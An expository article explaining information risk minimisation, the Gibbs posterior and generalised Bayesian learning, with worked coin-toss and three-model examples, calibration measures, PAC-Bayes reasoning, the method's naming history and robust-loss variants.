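# Information risk minimisation: generalised Bayesian learning, its PAC-Bayes bounds and the calibration of its predictions

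## What do training loss, Bayes' rule and calibration mean?

Information risk minimisation is a machine learning method that produces a probability distribution over models, whereas most methods produce a single model. Its objective favours distributions whose models fit the training data well on average, and penalises distance from the prior, a distribution the analyst fixed before seeing the data. Statisticians know much the same method as generalised Bayesian learning, the name used in Simeone and Romano's review *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025). Ordinary Bayesian statistics is a special case. The same objective appears in PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that gives proven upper limits on a learned model's loss on new data. The method is also claimed to produce probabilities that match observed frequencies better than those from ordinary training.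 Five coin tosses are enough to introduce most of these ideas.

### Training loss and population loss

A model is a rule for making predictions, and θ stands for the numbers that pin the rule down: one number for a coin, billions for a large neural network. A loss function ℓ(θ, z) scores how badly model θ did on a data point z. Given n data points z₁, …, zₙ, the training loss is the average

L_D(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ),

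and the population loss is the expected loss on a new point from the same source,

L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, z)].

The population loss is what matters in use, but nobody can compute it without knowing the source. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, therefore picks the single model with the lowest training loss. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, that model will normally not be the one with the lowest population loss. The training loss is a fair estimate of the population loss for a model chosen before anyone saw the data, but it is usually too low for a model chosen because its training loss was low, since the search favours models that fit these particular points well by chance. The difference L(θ) − L_D(θ) is the generalisation gap, and a model that has fitted chance features of its training data has overfitted.

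A fair coin tossed five times lands heads exactly four times in about one run in six. Model θ gives heads the probability θ, and its loss is log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, measured in nats. Standard training on such a run returns θ = 0.8, the observed frequency, with a training loss of 0.500. On future tosses this model will lose 0.916 on average, so its generalisation gap is 0.416. The model θ = 0.5 has a higher training loss, 0.693, but it also loses only 0.693 on future tosses.

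### Log-loss and KL divergence

Log-loss is a common choice because it gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and the forecaster announces r. The expected log-loss is

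−0.7 ln r − 0.3 ln(1 − r).

Its slope is zero only where 0.7/r = 0.3/(1 − r), which gives r = 0.7, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the only minimum. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves the general two-outcome case in the same way. Announcing 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.611 nats, and announcing 0.9 gives 0.765. Another rule that looks as natural, a penalty of one minus the probability given to what happened, encourages the forecaster to feign certainty. Under that rule, announcing 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while claiming certainty gives only 0.30. Under log-loss, a forecaster who claims certainty and turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty.

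The extra cost of announcing the wrong probabilities has a name of its own. The KL divergence of distribution q from distribution p is

KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)].

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. If outcomes follow q and the forecaster announces p, the expected log-loss exceeds the best achievable by exactly KL(q‖p), which is how Dawid and Musio show that log-loss is strictly proper. For the fair coin and the model that gives heads 0.8,

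KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats,

which is the difference between 0.916 and 0.693 in the coin example. With the two distributions swapped the answer is 0.193, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

The same argument applies to trained models. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) recommends strictly proper rules as training losses on the ground that minimising their average pushes a model towards the true distribution. However, properness concerns the expected loss under the true source, whereas training minimises the average loss over n observed points, so a strictly proper loss does not prevent overfitting. If four of five coin tosses land heads, the average loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.8, whatever the coin's true bias.

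### Bayes' rule and the mixture prediction

Bayesian statistics does not pick a winner. It starts from a prior p(θ), a distribution over models, and reweights each model by the probability that the model gave to the data:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ).

The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results to sum to one, which gives the new distribution, called the posterior. With log-loss, the product of probabilities equals exp(−n L_D(θ)), so a model's weight falls exponentially as its training loss rises.

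Suppose the only candidates for the coin are θ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with equal prior weight. Four heads and a tail then give:

| Model's probability of heads | Probability of the five tosses | Training loss | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.693 | 33.3% | 18.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.526 | 33.3% | 42.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.066 | 0.545 | 33.3% | 38.8% |

Standard training would return the model 0.7 and predict heads with probability 0.7. A Bayesian instead averages the three models' predictions, weighted by the posterior, and gets a mixture prediction of 0.741. A neural network has too many possible parameter settings to sum over, so in practice one draws models from the posterior and averages their probabilities, as Simeone and Romano describe.

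KL divergence can also compare distributions over models, and this use matters most for information risk minimisation. Under Bayes' rule, five tosses justify only a small move from the prior, to the posterior in the table, which lies 0.056 nats away. Putting all the weight on the model 0.7 would be a move of ln 3 = 1.10 nats, about twenty times as large.

The posterior narrows as more data arrive. Under suitable conditions, it concentrates on the candidate model closest to the true source in KL divergence. This holds even under misspecification, meaning that no candidate matches the source.

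### Calibration

Predictions are calibrated if events given probability r happen a fraction r of the time. For example, of 100 classifications each made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). If a bookmaker's calibrated forecasts give each of 100 bets a 0.6 chance of winning, and every winning bet pays the same amount, the bookmaker can budget for 60 payouts without knowing which bets will win. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves more generally that if forecasts are calibrated within each group of events that carry equal stakes, the total benefit they predict equals the total the decision-maker receives.

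To check a classifier, one sorts its test predictions into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and overconfidence shows up as points below it. The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Here is an invented case with 1,000 predictions:

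| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The expected calibration error is 0.010 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.065. Overall confidence (0.835) exceeds overall accuracy (0.790) by only 0.045, because underconfidence in the first bin offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. The same offsetting can happen within a bin, where the calibration error does not capture it, so its value depends on the bin boundaries. The usual form of the error also uses only the probability of the model's top-ranked class.

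Guo and colleagues brought this measure to wide attention. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories, they found that the average confidence of an old five-layer network was close to its accuracy, while that of a more accurate 110-layer network was well above its accuracy. They attributed this to a form of overfitting. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training log-loss further only by raising its confidence. In one run, log-loss on test images rose late in training because the network's probabilities got worse, even as the share of images it misclassified fell from 29% to 27%. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated, so a method meant to improve calibration can help some networks more than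 others.

A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) observes that in a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning may be calibrated without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart (2022) give a similar example in *Calibeating*, in which rain falls every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), and it is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

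Foster and Hart split the Brier score into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes were on those days. A forecaster who says 75% on every rainy day and 25% on every dry day has a refinement part of zero, so the calibration part and the Brier score are both 0.0625. This forecaster is miscalibrated but much more useful than the one who always says 50%. Foster and Hart conclude that one should judge expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. Likewise, a drop in a trained model's expected calibration error means little unless its log-loss or Brier score is also no worse.

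### Uncertainty that more data would remove

A probability of one half can describe two different situations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but they could look the word up in a dictionary, while nothing available would tell them how the coin will land. Randomness that more data would not remove is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance that more data would remove is called epistemic uncertainty.

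A distribution over models lets us measure the two separately. The total uncertainty of a prediction is its entropy, which is the expected log-loss if the predicted probabilities are right. For the mixture prediction of 0.741 in the coin example, this is 0.572 nats. The average entropy of the three models, weighted by the posterior, is 0.515 nats, which is the part due to the randomness of the toss. The remaining 0.057 nats come from disagreement among the models, which further tosses would gradually remove. Simeone and Romano add that the split is meaningful only if the prior and the models are sound.

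The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their names suggest. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that measuring an extra feature of each case can reduce the supposedly irreducible part. More data, meanwhile, reduce ignorance only if they bear on the question. In an example from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), a hidden fair coin decides the label at location 1, but every training point comes from location 0, where labels are unrelated coin flips. The uncertainty about location 1 is pure ignorance, yet it stays at ln 2 = 0.693 nats however large the training set grows. A single observation at location 1 removes it.

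Standard training keeps only the model that best fits the training data. On the five tosses it picks θ = 0.7, with a training loss of 0.526, and discards θ = 0.9, with a loss of 0.545, although one more head would have reversed their order. A neural network has far more than three possible settings, and many of them can fit the training data almost equally well while predicting different things about a new input. The single set of probabilities from the best-fitting setting doesn't show this disagreement. Information risk minimisation starts from the problem of which settings to keep and how much weight to give each.

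## What is information risk minimisation?

Information risk minimisation settles which models to keep, and how much weight to give each, by choosing the distribution q over models that minimises

F(q) = E_q[L_D] + KL(q‖p)/β.

The first term is the average training loss of a model drawn at random from q. Minimising this term alone would put all the weight on the model with the lowest training loss, which is standard training. The loss can be log-loss or any other measure of error, such as the share of images a classifier gets wrong.

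The second term penalises moving away from the prior p, which need not represent anyone's beliefs. In *Learning Bounds for a Generalized Family of Bayesian Posterior Distributions* (2003), Tong Zhang treats Bayesian methods simply as a way to generate statistical procedures and does not assume that the prior is true.

The KL penalty depends on how much of the prior q excludes. If q is restricted to a region that holds a share m of the prior, with the proportions inside it unchanged, the KL divergence is ln(1/m). This is 0.69 nats for half of the prior and 6.9 for a thousandth. Picking one model out of N equally weighted ones gives a penalty of ln N, which *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* (Zhang, 2006) shows is the highest for any distribution over those N models. If the prior is spread continuously over the possible settings, as it usually is for a neural network, a single setting holds no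 share of it and the penalty for picking one is infinite, so the solution is always a spread of models.

The inverse temperature β sets the relative weight of the two terms. At β = 10, each nat of movement adds 0.1 to the objective, so a move lowers the objective only if it reduces the average training loss by more than 0.1 per nat. The objective does not determine β.

### The Gibbs posterior

The minimiser has an exact formula. Let Z = E_p[exp(−β L_D)] be the average of exp(−β L_D) under the prior, and define

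g(θ) = p(θ) exp(−β L_D(θ)) / Z.

This distribution is the Gibbs posterior. Its logarithm is ln p(θ) − β L_D(θ) − ln Z, so for any q,

KL(q‖g) = E_q[ln q − ln g] = KL(q‖p) + β E_q[L_D] + ln Z.

Dividing by β and rearranging gives

F(q) = −(1/β) ln Z + KL(q‖g)/β.

Only the last term depends on q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals g. The Gibbs posterior is therefore the unique minimiser, and the minimum is −(1/β) ln E_p[exp(−β L_D)]. Zhang stated the result for log-loss in 2003 and left out the proof as straightforward.

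The proof needs Z to be finite. Z is always finite when the loss cannot fall below zero, because exp(−β L_D) is then at most one. *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses* (2020) points out that Z can be infinite for losses with no lower limit, such as the negative logarithm of a probability density, unless the prior meets extra conditions.

Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* that standard training is not guaranteed to have a solution. Suppose a coin lands heads five times out of five, and the candidates are all values of θ strictly between 0 and 1. The training loss −ln θ keeps falling towards 0 as θ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no candidate is best. With a uniform prior and β = 5, the Gibbs posterior still exists and has density 6θ⁵.

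The last equation of the proof also shows that using a distribution q other than g raises the objective by KL(q‖g)/β. This matters in practice because Z is an average over every possible model, which nobody can compute for a large network. A common alternative is variational inference, which searches only a convenient family of distributions, such as bell curves. Jose and Simeone (2020), in *Free Energy Minimization*, describe it as central to large-scale Bayesian computation. The equation implies that the member of the family with the lowest objective also has the smallest KL divergence from the Gibbs posterior g. The result can still be poor if the family contains nothing close to g.

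### An example with three models

Suppose three models have training losses of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and the prior gives them equal weight. At β = 10 the exponentials are e⁻¹ = 0.368, e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.522, gives weights of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The table compares this Gibbs posterior with some alternatives.

| Weights on the three models | Average training loss | KL(q‖p) | Objective at β = 10 |
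|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 (the prior) | 0.233 | 0 | 0.233 |
| 1, 0, 0 (standard training) | 0.100 | 1.099 | 0.210 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.120 | 0.598 | 0.180 |
| 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 (Gibbs posterior) | 0.136 | 0.385 | 0.175 |

The Gibbs posterior has a higher average training loss than standard training, but it moves only about a third as far from the prior. It also keeps a little weight on the worst model, because it never gives zero weight to a model that has weight under the prior and a finite training loss.

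The ratio of two models' weights is the ratio of their prior weights times exp(β × the difference in their training losses). If β = 10 and one model's loss is 0.10 lower, its odds against the other are multiplied by e, or about 2.72. Because only differences in loss matter, adding the same constant to every model's loss doesn't change the weights.

Changing β moves the solution between the prior and standard training:

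| β | Weights | Average training loss | KL(q‖p) | Minimum of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.233 | 0 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 0.378, 0.342, 0.280 | 0.218 | 0.007 | 0.226 |
| 10 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 0.136 | 0.385 | 0.175 |
| 100 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000 | 0.100 | 1.098 | 0.111 |
| → ∞ | 1, 0, 0 | 0.100 | 1.099 | 0.100 |

Both limits follow from the formula. As β goes to zero, every factor exp(−β L_D) goes to one, which leaves the prior. As β grows without bound, the odds of any worse model against the best one shrink to zero. If several models tie for the lowest loss, they share the weight in their prior proportions. *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (2024) adds that the second limit requires the prior to cover the whole class of models. Otherwise, standard training can return a model that the prior excluded, which the Gibbs posterior cannot do at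 any β.

Between the limits, the average training loss falls as β increases, because its rate of change with β is minus the variance of the training loss under the Gibbs posterior. At β = 10 in the example, the variance is 0.0044, so raising β to 11 lowers the average loss by about 0.004.

Some analysts may find it more natural to cap the KL divergence than to choose how strongly to penalise it. The tutorial slides *2024 ITW Tutorial PartIV* (2024) present the penalised problem alongside one that minimises the average training loss subject to such a cap. In the example, a cap of 0.385 nats gives the same weights as β = 10. Any distribution within the cap that had a lower average loss would also have a lower objective at β = 10, which is impossible because these weights already minimise that objective.

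Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence, however, changes the weights. Perlaza and colleagues distinguish the usual penalty, KL(q‖p), from the reversed one, KL(p‖q). Under the reversed penalty, a model's weight is proportional to p(θ)/(c + L_D(θ)), where the constant c makes the weights sum to one. Weight therefore falls much more slowly as the loss rises. With the same three models and β = 10, the weights become 0.681, 0.224 and 0.096, so the worst model has almost three times as much weight as under the usual penalty.

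### The Donsker–Varadhan inequality

Nothing in the proof depended on L_D being a training loss. Replacing −β L_D with any function f(θ) for which the averages exist gives

E_q[f] ≤ KL(q‖p) + ln E_p[exp(f)],

with equality when q(θ) ∝ p(θ) exp(f(θ)). This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which bears the names of the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. Zhang proves it in the same few lines and describes it as a well-known convex duality. Jose and Simeone reach it through the general theory of such dualities, in which every convex function has a partner, its Fenchel dual, found by maximising a linear function minus the original one. The dual of KL(q‖p), as a function of q, is ln E_p[exp(f)].

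The analyst chooses p before seeing the data but q afterwards, so q may well favour models for which f happens to be large. The inequality is useful because it bounds the average of f under q by a quantity that involves p but not q, plus a term that grows as q moves away from p.

To get a statement about new data, take f to be β times the generalisation gap. Dividing by β and moving the training loss to the right-hand side gives

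E_q[L] ≤ E_q[L_D] + KL(q‖p)/β + (1/β) ln E_p[exp(β(L − L_D))].

The first two terms on the right are the objective of information risk minimisation, and the third does not depend on q. The q that minimises the objective therefore also minimises an upper bound on the average population loss, which is how Jose and Simeone justify the method.

Suppose the three models in the example have population losses of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.40. The model that looked best in training then has the largest gap, 0.15, while the other gaps are 0.02 and zero. At β = 10 the third term is one tenth of ln[(e^1.5 + e^0.2 + 1)/3], or 0.080, and the same 0.080 applies to every q:

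| Weights | Objective | Upper limit on population loss | Average population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.314 | 0.290 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.210 | 0.290 | 0.250 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.180 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.255 | 0.247 |

The Gibbs posterior has the lowest upper limit, and in this example it does slightly better than standard training on new data. The weights 0.8, 0.2 and 0 do better still, so minimising an upper limit does not guarantee the lowest actual loss. With other population losses, standard training could have done better than the Gibbs posterior.

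We can't evaluate this inequality directly because its third term contains the population loss, which is unknown. PAC-Bayes bounds replace that term with something computable, but they require assumptions about the loss and have a small probability of failing. They all start from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality or a closely related one.

### Energy and temperature

The words "Gibbs" and "temperature" come from physics. In the 1870s and 1880s, Hermann von Helmholtz and Josiah Willard Gibbs introduced free energy to measure how much work a closed system can do at constant temperature. Jose and Simeone give the example of a box of gas. If all the molecules move to the left, they can drive a turbine, but if the same energy is spread over random motion, much of it is useless. The free energy is E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy, a measure of disorder.

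To see the correspondence, take a prior that gives N models equal weight. The KL divergence is then ln N − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of q, and the objective becomes

F(q) = E_q[L_D] − H(q)/β + (ln N)/β.

The last term is a constant, and the rest is a free energy with training loss as the energy and 1/β as the temperature. Li (2018) similarly describes the Gibbs posterior as a random form of empirical risk minimisation that gives low probability to configurations with high energy. The posterior stays close to the prior at high temperatures and concentrates on the models with the lowest training loss as the temperature falls.

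The correspondence has a practical use. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is a training method that takes ordinary downhill steps on the training loss and adds random noise to each one. Chen, Bu and Wornell (2023), in *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*, write the step as

θ_new = θ − η∇L_D(θ) + √(2η/β) ζ,

where η is the step size, ∇L_D(θ) is the slope of the training loss and ζ is standard Gaussian noise. A larger β means less noise. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of θ settles close to the Gibbs posterior for a flat prior, and a further term in the slope accounts for any other prior. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) gives this as one reason to study Gibbs posteriors, next to their role as minimisers of PAC-Bayes bounds.

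The analogy is only mathematical. A physicist can measure the temperature of a gas, but the analyst has to choose β. Physics also gives no reason to expect that a distribution with low free energy will predict well on new data. Justifying that expectation requires an argument about the generalisation gap, such as the inequality above.

### Where the method and its names come from

Researchers came to this problem from several directions and gave it different names. The exponential formula comes from statistical mechanics, where *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* traces it to Gibbs's work of 1902. By the late 1990s, machine learning researchers were using the "Gibbs algorithm", which draws a model at random from the Gibbs posterior and predicts with it. Zhang's 1999 paper, *Theoretical Analysis of a Class of Randomized Regularization Methods*, stated that no successful theory yet explained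 how such algorithms generalise, and tried to develop one.

His 2003 paper treated a family of modified Bayesian posteriors as solutions to a regularised training problem with log-loss. *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* (2006) then defined a general "information complexity minimization" estimator. It chooses q to minimise

n E_q[L_D] + λ_Z KL(q‖p),

where L_D is again the average log-loss and λ_Z is Zhang's weight on the penalty. Dividing by n turns this into the objective F(q) with β = n/λ_Z, and λ_Z = 1 gives ordinary Bayes. The estimator is broader than the Gibbs posterior in one respect, because Zhang lets the analyst restrict q to any chosen set of distributions. With no restriction, the solution is the Gibbs posterior. The same framework covers minimum description length, a method that picks the model giving the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The paper goes on to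 prove how fast such estimators approach the true distribution.

The title of that paper explains the word "information". An older theory measured the complexity of a class of models by covering it with a grid of N representative models and taking ln N. Zhang replaced ln N with the KL divergence from the prior, which also works when the model is chosen at random and when the prior weights are unequal. He preferred it partly because computing with a grid over a realistic class is usually impossible, while sampling from a distribution is often feasible.

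It is less clear who first used the phrase "information risk minimisation". Jose and Simeone use it for exactly the objective F(q) and cite a companion paper, Zhang's *Information-theoretic upper and lower bounds for statistical estimation* (2006). Chen and colleagues credit the same paper with the framework. But the phrase is not in that paper's title or its index keywords, which include "Gibbs algorithm" and "PAC-Bayes". The abstract describes "a general randomized estimation method", which follows from an inequality that Zhang named the information exponential inequality. The safest conclusion is that the method is Zhang's and later papers made the name common.

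The mathematician Olivier Catoni worked on the same distributions in the same years as Zhang, but he started from classification, while Zhang started from density estimation. Catoni proved PAC-Bayes theorems for classifiers, and *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Randomized Empirical Risk Minimizers* later extended them to other kinds of statistical inference. *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* cites Catoni's 2007 monograph for the term "Gibbs posterior". Information risk minimisation therefore came from more than one person. According to Li, econometricians and statisticians also took up the Gibbs posterior, in papers from 2003 and 2008.

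Perlaza and colleagues call the method "empirical risk minimization with relative entropy regularization", where relative entropy is another term for KL divergence. They treat information risk minimisation as the special case in which the prior is a probability distribution. Their version also allows priors with infinite total weight, such as equal weight on each of infinitely many models. With such a prior, a solution may not exist. For example, if all the equally weighted models have a training loss below 1, the exponentials exp(−β L_D) sum to infinity and can't be rescaled to sum to one.

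The names matter less than the conventions that come with them, since the same symbol can mean opposite things. These are the main ones:

| Source | Name for the problem or its solution | Objective | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2003 | α-Bayesian posterior | α E_q[L_D] + KL(q‖p)/n | αn |
| Zhang, 2006 | Information complexity minimisation | n E_q[L_D] + λ KL(q‖p) | n/λ |
| Jose and Simeone | Free energy minimisation | E_q[L_D] + T KL(q‖p) | 1/T |
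| Perlaza and colleagues | Empirical risk minimisation with relative entropy regularisation | E_q[L_D] + λ KL(q‖p) | 1/λ |
| Chen and colleagues | Information risk minimisation | E_q[L_D] + KL(q‖p)/β | β |

In the two papers that use λ, a large value gives the data little weight, whereas in the notation used here, where λ = β/n, it gives them a lot. The table of solutions in *Free Energy Minimization* gives the minimum as −ln E_p[exp(−L/T)], which is correct only at T = 1 and otherwise needs a factor of T in front. In *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022), which has a section on information risk minimisation, ordinary Bayes corresponds to β = 1, so the β used here is n times its β.

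Both *Learning with Limited Samples* and Chen and colleagues shorten the name to IRM. Most machine learning researchers would read IRM as invariant risk minimisation, a method that Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a different problem. Invariant risk minimisation takes training data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries, and looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment. The aim is to ignore patterns that hold in only some environments. Information risk minimisation does not need data divided into environments, and its bounds concern new data from the same source as the training data.

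## In what sense does it generalise Bayes' rule?

Bayes' rule is the special case of information risk minimisation in which the loss is log-loss and β = n. The factor exp(−β L_D(θ)) in the Gibbs posterior is then the probability of the data under model θ, so the Gibbs posterior is the same as the Bayesian posterior. The Bayesian posterior therefore minimises E_q[L_D] + KL(q‖p)/n. In the example with five coin tosses and three possible biases, this objective is 0.575 for the Bayesian posterior, 0.588 for the prior and 0.746 when all the weight is on the best-fitting model.

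Mathematicians have known since 1975 that the Bayesian posterior minimises the expected negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from the prior, and the economist Arnold Zellner rediscovered this for statistics in 1988. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, conclude that the posterior is only as suitable for a task as the objective it minimises. The posterior also minimises many other objectives, such as the KL divergence from itself, which could be raised as an objection. They reply that such an objective is defined using the posterior, whereas the first objective shows how the posterior trades off fit to the data against closeness to the prior.

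They add that ordinary Bayesian inference relies on three assumptions: the prior captures exactly what the analyst knows, one of the models produced the data, and computing power is unlimited. None of these holds for neural networks. The usual default prior, for instance, gives every weight an independent bell curve centred on zero, which implies that one setting of the weights is the most likely and that the weights are unrelated. But many settings work equally well, and the best weights in one layer depend on those in the layer before.

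In the published version of their work, Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, propose choosing three ingredients separately: a loss, a divergence D that penalises distance from the prior, and a set of allowed distributions. The solution minimises E_q[L_D] + D(q‖p)/n over the allowed q. Taking D = KL/λ gives information risk minimisation with β = λn. Several known methods differ only in these choices:

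| Method | Loss | Divergence from the prior | Allowed q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | Log-loss | KL | All |
| Tempered Bayes | Log-loss | KL/λ, with λ < 1 | All |
| Gibbs posterior | Any | KL/λ | All |
| Variational inference | Log-loss | KL | A convenient family |
| Generalised variational inference | Any | Any | A convenient family |

### A loss in place of a likelihood

Suppose a clinic wants to know its median waiting time. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a model of the whole distribution of waits, even though the clinic wants only one number, and the choice of model can affect the answer. *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses* notes that two common families, the gamma and the Pareto, both allow a quantile such as the median to take any value, yet inferences about it may be much better under one than under the other.

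Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, use the loss |θ − z| instead. Raising θ slightly increases this loss for every wait below θ and reduces it by the same amount for every wait above, so the expected loss over the population is lowest at the median, where half the waits lie on each side. The clinic doesn't need a model of the distribution.

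Suppose the prior is uniform over whole minutes from 0 to 10, and λ = 1. The total loss is 46 for θ = 4, 47 for 3 and 5, and 50 for 2 and 6. The Gibbs posterior gives 4 minutes a weight of 56%, 3 and 5 minutes 21% each, and 2 and 6 minutes 1% each. If the longest wait were 460 minutes instead, every candidate's total loss would rise by 414 and the weights would stay the same. A Bayesian with a normal model and a flat prior would centre the posterior on the mean, which the same change would raise from 12 to 94.8 minutes.

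Bayes' rule gives the same weights as the Gibbs posterior if the model is a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|z − θ|). But the clinic can use the Gibbs posterior without assuming that waits follow this distribution, which allows negative waits.

Bissiri and colleagues also apply the idea to data on 918 colon cancer patients and 15,608 genetic markers. Their loss depends on the order in which patients died, but not on the exact times. This lets them estimate each marker's effect without modelling how the underlying risk of death changes over time, which a full Bayesian analysis would require.

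### Losses that limit the pull of outliers

Log-loss can give a few odd data points enormous influence. *Variational Approximations for Robust Bayesian Inference via Rho-Posteriors* (Khribch and Alquier, 2026) repeats an example by the statistician Lucien Birgé. Almost all the data are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, but a sample of any size has, on average, two points between 0.1 and 0.9. Each model is a uniform distribution from 0 to θ. The model with θ = 0.1 describes the source almost perfectly, but it assigns zero probability to any point above 0.1, so one such point makes its log-loss infinite and Bayes' rule excludes it.

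A robust loss limits this penalty. Knoblauch and colleagues use one that comes from a family known as β-divergences, whose β has nothing to do with inverse temperature. It replaces −ln p(z | θ) with

−p(z | θ)ᵇ/b + (1/(1 + b)) ∫ p(x | θ)¹⁺ᵇ dx,

where b is a small positive number. As b approaches zero, this becomes log-loss plus a constant. The rule is still strictly proper, so if one model matches the source, that model has the lowest population loss.

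For a normal model with a standard deviation of 1, the integral does not depend on θ. The table shows how strongly a data point pulls on θ, measured by how fast the loss falls as θ moves towards the point:

| Distance of the point from θ | Log-loss, normal model | Absolute error | Robust loss, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | Less than 0.000001 |

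Under log-loss, the most distant point pulls hardest. Under the robust loss it has practically no effect.

Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate the difference with measurements from drilling a well, where the task is to detect each new layer of rock as the data arrive. Events such as earthquakes left odd readings inside some layers. The ordinary posterior produced false boundaries, which a posterior with the robust loss avoided. However, a robust loss does not separate faulty readings from rare events that matter, so it suits an analyst who wants to describe typical behaviour.

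Khribch and Alquier work with a different robust method, the ρ-posterior, which compares models in pairs. Let x be the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to a data point. Bayes' rule uses the logarithm of x, whereas the ρ-posterior uses (√x − 1)/(√x + 1), which always lies between −1 and 1, so no single point can rule a model out. The original version scored each model against the alternative that made it look worst, which was too hard to compute. Khribch and Alquier replace this worst case with a smooth average over alternatives and search a restricted family of distributions. In their experiments, the method did better than standard ones on contaminated data and about as well on clean data, with a similar amount of computation.

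### The weight, the allowed distributions and the divergence

Ordinary Bayes needs no separate weight λ on the loss because a probability has no units, but most other losses do. If the clinic records the same waits in hours, every loss is 60 times smaller, and at λ = 1 the posterior weight on 4 minutes falls from 56% to 10%, barely above its prior weight of 9%. Martin and Syring (2022) point out in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* that standard training avoids this problem, since multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which θ minimises it. But a Gibbs posterior balances the loss against the prior, so it depends on the loss's scale and someone has to choose λ.

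Restricting q to a chosen family of distributions gives variational inference. Many statisticians regard the result as an approximation to the true posterior, but Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas prefer to call it the best available solution to the same problem. For neural networks, the family usually treats all the weights as independent, and they say such a family rarely contains anything close to the exact posterior.

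Replacing KL with another divergence changes how the prior affects the spread of the solution. Knoblauch and colleagues often use Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case. In a simulation with 50 data points and a badly chosen prior, the KL penalty gave misleading uncertainty estimates, while a Rényi penalty gave reasonable ones. The Rényi penalty also worked well with a good prior.

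The result can depend on whether the new divergence is measured from the prior or from the exact posterior. In another simulation, Knoblauch and colleagues drew 100 points from an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred on 0 and 2. Swapping the two centres leaves the predictions unchanged, so the exact posterior has two peaks, but the search was limited to distributions with one peak. Penalising Rényi divergence from the prior gave a distribution around one of the two peaks. Minimising Rényi divergence from the exact posterior, as some earlier methods do, gave a distribution centred between the peaks, where the fit is poor. Its predictions captured neither bell curve.

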